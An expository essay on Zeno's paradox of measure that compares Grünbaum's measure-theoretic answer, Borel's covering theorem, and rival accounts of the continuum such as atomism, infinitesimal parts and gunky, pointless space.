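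Grünbaum did not think this made geometry merely a matter of words. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he held that the facts of nature limit our choice of geometry even more than Einstein had recognised. But *Grunbaum's Metrical Conventionalism*, a dissertation on this part of his work, argues that nothing Cantor proved compels us to accept Grünbaum's inference. The number and order of the points do not fix the length of an interval, but something else might. For instance, the distance between two points could be a basic fact about them, which rods help us to discover. The answer to Zeno works on either view, since it requires only that length is not a sum over points.

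### Clark's version

Clark (2012) summarizes this answer in "The Paradox of Plurality (Extension)", a four-page entry in *Paradoxes from A to Z*. He describes the paradox as "rather less easy to handle" than Zeno's others. He imagines someone endlessly halving a line and all its parts in thought, and poses the same dilemma as Salmon about the size of the resulting parts. If they have any size at all, he writes, the line must be infinitely long.

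The last claim is too strong, because it holds only if the parts are equal or do not shrink fast enough. Clark knows this, since he adds up 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … in his entry on Achilles and the tortoise, and he specifies equal lengths when he later discusses points. Salmon avoids the problem by explaining at the start why ultimate parts could not be unequal.

Clark gives Grünbaum's solution. A line has uncountably many points of length zero, and the sum of uncountably many zeros is "no more defined than is division by zero". Dividing 1 by 0 is undefined because no number gives 1 when multiplied by 0. Dividing 0 by 0 is a closer comparison, because every number gives 0 when multiplied by 0, so there is no single answer. Similarly, a line of any length can consist of points of length zero.

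The comparison with division by zero fails in one respect, because no definition of division by zero can keep the ordinary rules of arithmetic, whereas Salmon sees no contradiction in stipulating that uncountably many zeros add up to zero. Clark warns that extending the definition of a sum in this way would rule out a consistent theory of length, but that is true only if we also insist that the length of a line is the sum of the lengths of its points. His better argument is that a one-millimetre line has as many points as a one-metre line. He concludes that even if we defined uncountable sums, we could not use them to find a line's length.

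### Halvings as binary digits

A technical note at the end of Clark's entry explains how repeated halving is related to points. He takes the interval from 0 to 1 without its left end point, written (0, 1], where the round bracket excludes an end and the square bracket includes it. To find the code for a point, we keep halving whichever interval contains it. We write 0 if the point is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. A point exactly at the cut belongs to the left half. For the point 1/3, the first four halvings go as follows:

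| Halving | Left half | Right half | Half containing 1/3 | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1/2] | (1/2, 1] | left | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1/4] | (1/4, 1/2] | right | 1 |
| 3 | (1/4, 3/8] | (3/8, 1/2] | left | 0 |
| 4 | (1/4, 5/16] | (5/16, 3/8] | right | 1 |

The digits continue to alternate, which gives 0.010101… in binary. The places after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths, sixteenths and so on, so this number is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which equals 1/3.

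Clark's rule about cuts gives each point only one code. The point 1/2 goes to the left at the first halving and to the right at every later one, so its code is 0.0111…. The other binary expression for 1/2 is 0.1000…, which means going right first and left every time after that. The intervals on that path all have 1/2 as their left end, and Clark's intervals leave out the left end, so they don't contain 1/2. They would if they included both ends.

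Some endless sequences of halvings therefore lead to no point. If we always choose the left half, we get (0, 1], (0, 1/2], (0, 1/4] and so on. None of these intervals contains 0, and every number greater than 0 eventually drops out. For example, 0.001 is gone after ten halvings, when the interval ends at 1/1,024. The digits for this sequence are all 0s. Clark uses only non-terminating fractions, which contain infinitely many 1s, so none of his codes corresponds to it.

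He does not quite explain why each of his own codes picks out a single point. He writes that it does so because the lengths of the intervals tend to zero, but that is also true of the intervals that always go left. The shrinking lengths guarantee only that the intervals have at most one common point. They have at least one because each 1 in the code moves the left end of the interval further to the right. With infinitely many 1s, the point the intervals close in on lies to the right of every left end, so no interval excludes it.

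Clark also uses the codes to show in another way that the points are uncountable. He represents each code by the set of places where it has a 1, so the code for 1/3 becomes the set of even numbers. Every infinite set of positive whole numbers corresponds to exactly one point. Cantor proved that there are uncountably many sets of whole numbers. Only countably many of them are finite, so there are uncountably many infinite sets, and therefore uncountably many points.

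Clark then points out that halving never produces an interval consisting of a single point. Every interval in the sequence for 1/3 contains uncountably many points, but only 1/3 belongs to all of them, because each other point drops out at some stage. The point 0.34, for instance, is gone by the eighth halving, when the interval is 1/256 long. The halvings do not produce a list of points either. Each round leaves a finite number of intervals, so all the rounds together produce only countably many, but there are uncountably many ways to choose left or right without end. This removes part of the puzzle about complete division, since the points were already in the line and no last cut has to produce them.

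Clark's entry explains points and length clearly but is a poor guide to Zeno. Clark does not mention Simplicius or the lost smallness argument, and he replaces bodies that have one part beyond another with an abstract line. He also does not indicate that philosophers dispute the solution. His reading list contains only Grünbaum and Salmon, although Sherry had argued more than twenty years earlier, in *Zeno's Metrical Paradox Revisited* (1988), that Grünbaum's answer was ad hoc.

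## Objections to Grünbaum and rival accounts of the line

### Is it arbitrary to refuse to add the zeros?

Sherry argues in *Zeno's Metrical Paradox Revisited* that Grünbaum's answer is ad hoc. He grants that measure theory defuses Zeno's reasoning, since anyone who accepts the theory can reject the conclusion that a line of points has no length. But he denies that it refutes Zeno, because it does not show where Zeno went wrong. The answer can seem ad hoc because mathematicians add the lengths of finitely or countably many parts, but stop just where going on would give an unwelcome result.

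*Do Simple Infinitesimal Parts Solve Zeno's Paradox of Measure?* gives a definition of a sum that works for a collection of any size, provided none of its numbers is negative. We take the total of every finite selection from the collection, and the sum is the smallest number that none of these totals exceeds. For 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, this gives the usual answer, 1. For zeros, every finite total is zero, so the sum is zero however many there are.

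The problem comes from a further rule, that the length of a whole always equals the sum of the lengths of its parts, even when there are uncountably many parts. The usual reply to Sherry is that this rule would make every segment's length zero and so undermine the theory of length.

A theorem in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare strengthens the reply. There is exactly one way to assign non-negative sizes to the Borel sets, which are all the sets we can build from segments by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions, so that countable additivity holds and the segment from *a* to *b* has length *b* − *a*. A single point is a Borel set, and these conditions make its length zero. So the failure of the wider rule follows from general principles about length, not from an exception added to deal with Zeno.

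Ehrlich, by contrast, is willing to let the zeros add up to zero. As Huggett explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ehrlich points out that we can stipulate this safely because the length of a line is not the sum of the lengths of its points. Nobody can then accuse mathematicians of withholding a definition. In *An Essay in Honor of Adolf Grünbaum’s Ninetieth Birthday*, Ehrlich concludes that the paradox shows only that the standard theory of geometrical magnitude conflicts with a "misguided system of length measurement". He first presented this reply in 1984, in response to an early version of Sherry's paper, and published it thirty years later.

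Huggett adds that some people may still insist that a line's length is the sum of the lengths of any complete collection of its parts. They should conclude that points are not, strictly speaking, parts of a line in the way that halves and quarters are. This brings them close to Aristotle, who thought a line has points but does not consist of them.

In *Against Pointillisme about Geometry*, Butterfield agrees that length belongs to the line as a whole, but saying so does not identify the paradox's false premise. According to measure theory, the false premise is that the lengths of the parts add up to the length of the line however it is divided. Butterfield also notes that mass behaves in the same way, since each point-sized part of a continuous body has zero mass although the body does not. The restriction on adding is therefore not peculiar to lines, which counts against the charge that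 it is ad hoc, though a critic could call mass a second case of the same puzzle.

Settling the dispute requires a reason for limiting addition to countable collections that doesn't depend on the lengths of segments. So far, the main reason is that extending addition to uncountable collections contradicts those lengths. That is a good reason for anyone who believes that a metre rod is a metre long, as Zeno's opponents did. It would not have persuaded Zeno, so Sherry is right that the answer defends his opponents without exposing an error he would have had to admit.

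### Does uncountability explain length?

A segment has uncountably many points, but so do some sets with no length. The best-known example is the Cantor set, which Cantor described in 1883. To build it on a one-metre rod, we remove the middle third but leave its two end points. We then do the same to each remaining piece, and so on without end.

The first round removes 1/3 of a metre, the second removes two pieces of 1/9, and the third removes four pieces of 1/27. After *n* rounds, (2/3)ⁿ metres remain, which is about 1.7 centimetres after ten rounds and 0.3 millimetres after twenty. This remainder shrinks towards zero, so the removed lengths 1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + … add up to the whole metre.

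Yet many points are never removed. The end points of every gap remain, starting with 1/3 and 2/3. There are only countably many end points, but other points remain too, such as 1/4. After the first round, 1/4 is in the left piece, three quarters of the way along it. After the second round, it is in the right-hand part of that piece, a quarter of the way along, just as it was on the whole rod. The pattern therefore repeats, and 1/4 never falls in a middle third.

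Every endless sequence of lefts and rights leads to one point in this way. Different sequences lead to different points, because a gap separates each left piece from its neighbour on the right. There are uncountably many such sequences, so the Cantor set has uncountably many points, but its length is zero.

Given countable additivity, a set of points must be uncountable to have positive length, but being uncountable is not enough. The Cantor set is uncountable and has length zero, so something else must explain why the segment has positive length.

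Huggett reports that Reese, Vazquez and Weinstein (2022) have challenged the usual account of both the ancient paradox and its nineteenth-century solution. On their reading, when Aristotle argues that points cannot make up a magnitude, he assumes only that a point is no bigger than any segment containing it, and does not add zeros. Since a point lies inside segments as short as we like, and there are no infinitesimal lengths, it has no length.

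We can test whether a collection of points has length by covering it with segments. Segments with a total length of at most a millimetre can cover all the fractions on a metre rod, and the same method shows that no list of points has any length.

This becomes a paradox when we ask about the whole rod. Every stretch of the rod, however short, contains fractions, so the strips reach into every stretch and seem to cover all of it. If they did, a millimetre of strip would cover a metre of rod, and by this test the rod would have no length. Having uncountably many points would not guarantee the rod a length, because the Cantor set also has uncountably many points, and we can cover it with about a million segments totalling 0.3 millimetres.

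Émile Borel provided what was missing in a thesis that he submitted in 1893. He proved that if countably many open intervals (intervals without their end points) cover a closed segment (one that includes its end points), then finitely many of those intervals already cover it. We can prove this by repeated halving:

1. Suppose that no finite selection of the intervals covers the rod. Then there must be a half that no finite selection covers, because finite selections for both halves would together be a finite selection for the rod.
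2. The same reasoning applies to that half, then to one of its halves, and so on. These shrinking pieces close in on a single point of the rod.
3. One of the open intervals contains that point. Since the interval has no end points, it extends some distance beyond the point on each side.
4. Eventually the pieces become shorter than this distance, so that one interval covers a whole piece. This contradicts the choice of a piece that no finite selection covers.

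We still need to show that finitely many intervals with a total length below one metre cannot cover the rod. If they did, one would contain the rod's left end, another would contain the point where the first stops, a third the point where the second stops, and so on past the right end. Each interval in this chain begins before the previous one stops, so their total length would be more than a metre. The strips over the fractions therefore leave most of the rod uncovered, even if we widen them slightly and drop their end points.

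Step 2 relies on the rod having a point wherever the pieces close in. A line made only of fractions has no point at the square root of 1/2, for example, and Borel's theorem fails for it, since strips totalling a millimetre cover the entire line. The Cantor set has a different kind of gap, with whole stretches missing. On this account, a segment has length because it has neither kind of gap. It follows that its points are uncountable. If we could list all the points of the rod, strips with a total length less than the rod's could cover them, and Borel's theorem rules that out.

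This changes philosophers' usual history, in which Cantor's discovery of uncountable collections made the solution possible. Mathematicians in the 1880s knew that the line is uncountable but still had trouble defining the size of a set of points. They allowed only finitely many covering intervals, which gives the fractions between 0 and 1 a size of 1. Axel Harnack saw in 1885 that the size drops to zero with an endless list of intervals. Cantor wrote to Paul Tannery in 1888 that no Zeno would find a contradiction in his concept of the continuum, but Borel's proof came only five years later.

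Grünbaum's main point still holds, since countable additivity does not apply to all the points of a segment. But counting the points cannot prove that the ordinary lengths of segments are consistent with countable additivity. That proof requires Borel's theorem.

The mathematics is settled, but the reading of Aristotle is less certain. In the passage on complete division, he speaks of putting points together, not of covering them. The new reading gets some support from *Physics* 215b, where he says a line does not exceed a point because there is no ratio between them, just as there is none between 4 and 0. This shows that he compared points with lengths, but not that he thought of covering endless collections. Borel's proof would also have been hard for an ancient geometer to accept, because it repeatedly chooses a half without giving a procedure for finding the right one.

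### Smallest parts that have some size

Grünbaum's critics can also question whether the smallest parts of a line have zero size. In 1983 the philosopher Brian Skyrms published an analysis of the paradox that Norton, in *Paradoxes of Measure*, recommends as the detailed account. Drawing on Skyrms, Chen separates five premises that together produce the contradiction:

1. We can divide a continuous thing into smaller and smaller parts without limit. Atomists deny this.
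2. If so, we can divide it into infinitely many parts of equal size. Aristotle denies this, as do philosophers who think that space has no smallest parts.
3. Every part has either zero size or some ordinary positive size. Believers in infinitesimal parts deny this.
4. The size of a whole is the sum of the sizes of its separate parts. The standard view denies this for uncountably many parts.
5. Zeros always add up to zero, however many there are. Ehrlich can accept this, while Grünbaum leaves the uncountable sum undefined.

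Atomists can keep the other four premises, but they have trouble with distances. In 1949 the mathematician Hermann Weyl imagined a square made of tiny tiles. If each side has four tiles, so does the diagonal, which therefore seems to be as long as the side. By Pythagoras's theorem it should be about 5.7 tiles long. Smaller tiles do not help, because a square with a million tiles along each side also has a million along its diagonal. If we count only moves between tiles that share an edge, the path from corner to corner is a zigzag of seven tiles, which is too long. Chen thinks atomists have a good reply, but they need some account of distance other than counting tiles.

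Skyrms explored denying premise 3. He suggested giving each point an infinitesimal size, so that no part of a line has zero size. But his sizes are only finitely additive, meaning that the rule for adding parts covers only finitely many at a time. A segment's size is therefore still not the sum of the sizes of its points. Chen objects that this removes much of the reason for giving points a size, since points of zero size seemed wrong because their sizes did not add up to the size of the segment.

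Her own theory does better here. It uses nonstandard analysis, which Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s. Nonstandard analysis adds infinitesimals and infinite numbers to the ordinary numbers. If *N* is an infinite whole number in this system, a segment can consist of *N* smallest parts, each of length 1/*N*, with a total length of *N* × 1/*N* = 1. This new kind of sum treats some infinite collections as though they were finite. Whenever a region has a size, that size is the sum of the sizes of its separate parts.

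However, many regions of Chen's line have no measurable length. Suppose someone walks half a mile, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on. In ordinary mathematics the whole walk covers one mile. On Chen's line the walk never reaches the parts infinitely close to the one-mile mark, so its length is not exactly one mile. Its length is not one mile minus some infinitesimal either, because whichever infinitesimal we choose, the walk also misses parts further back. Chen concludes that the walk has no measurable length. The theory answers the argument about smallest parts, but it can't answer Zeno's other argument simply by saying that 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … equals 1.

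The standard view also has regions without a size. The Banach–Tarski theorem shows that we can divide a ball into finitely many pieces and rearrange them into two balls of the original size, so some of the pieces cannot have a volume. But the theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that certain sets exist without saying how to construct them. Chen's unmeasurable regions do not depend on that axiom.

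Weyl's argument also applies to Chen's theory, since a square with *N* tiles along each side has *N* along its diagonal. Her smallest parts have a size but are indivisible, so Zeno would ask about their left and right halves. Chen replies that our intuitions about halves may be unreliable for infinitesimals. Even so, she finds no clear advantage over ordinary atoms.

### Space without points

Philosophers call space "gunky" if every part of it has further parts. Such a space has no smallest parts whose sizes we need to add. According to *A Whiteheadian-type description of Euclidean spaces, spheres, tori and Tychonoff cubes* (2012), Theodore de Laguna thought that points, lines and planes had no separate existence, and proposed basing geometry on more realistic things. A. N. Whitehead developed a theory of this kind in the 1920s.

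Some of these theories keep points but treat them as secondary to regions. Butterfield and Isham explain in *Some Possible Roles for Topos Theory in Quantum Theory and Quantum Gravity* that the original idea was to start with regions and construct points from them, which recovers familiar geometry. Other theories allow spaces in which nothing corresponds to points.

A space without points also avoids a puzzle about contact. If two solid bodies both include their surfaces, they must either share some points or have a gap between them. Gunky space has no surfaces without thickness, so the puzzle does not arise.

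But this approach has a problem with adding lengths. *Infinitesimal Gunk* (Chen 2023) presents an argument by Frank Arntzenius that resembles the construction of the Cantor set. We take the middle quarter of a one-metre line, then the middle 1/16 of a metre from each of the two remaining pieces, then the middle 1/64 from each of the next four, and so on. The pieces we take add up to 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, or half a metre.

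On a line made of points, the points left over account for the other half metre, although they contain no segment. A gunky line has no such remainder, because each of its parts contains some stretch of the line, and every stretch overlaps one of the pieces we took. The pieces therefore make up the whole line, which is one metre long, but by countable additivity their total length is only half a metre.

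Jeffrey Russell found that even finite additivity fails if we measure gunky regions in the obvious way. The pieces from the odd-numbered rounds do not overlap those from the even-numbered rounds. But the first group measures 5/6 of a metre and the second 2/3, which adds up to a metre and a half, because each measurement includes the leftover half metre.

Each solution has a drawback. Arntzenius accepts regions that have a size but contain no stretch of space. This preserves countable additivity but brings back something like the scattered points that the theory was supposed to remove. Russell rejects countable additivity and keeps finite additivity, with a more limited way of measuring. As a result, the total length of the pieces depends on how they are arranged. Arntzenius's pieces measure half a metre when laid end to end but a whole metre in their original places.

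Chen's solution allows infinitesimal regions that we can always divide further. Unlike her earlier theory, it has no smallest parts, so she can easily answer Zeno's question about the halves of such parts. She argues that rearranging countably many pieces never changes their total size. But countable additivity still fails, some regions still have no size, and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … again has no definite total.

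No argument so far rules out all but one of these accounts. The standard view has the simplest theory of endless sums, but it requires rejecting the idea that a thing with size cannot consist entirely of things without size. Chen considers this a substantial drawback. For someone mainly concerned with Zeno's largeness argument, though, it seems a smaller drawback than losing the sum of the halves.

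### From geometry to bodies

Salmon recognised that a consistent theory of the line does not establish what physical space is like. Chen notes that physicists are designing experiments to investigate the structure of space. She also cites Tim Maudlin's remark that many physicists expect that reconciling quantum theory with general relativity will require some kind of atomic structure. If they are right, the standard account could be a consistent answer to Zeno and still be false of physical space.

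Zeno's argument was about bodies, things with thickness and bulk, and these raise a separate question. Butterfield argues that even classical mechanics, which treats space as made of points, cannot describe a continuous body point by point. It has to refer to extended regions of the body and the relations between them. The structure of space also does not determine the structure of bodies, since a body made of finitely many indivisible particles could occupy infinitely divisible space.
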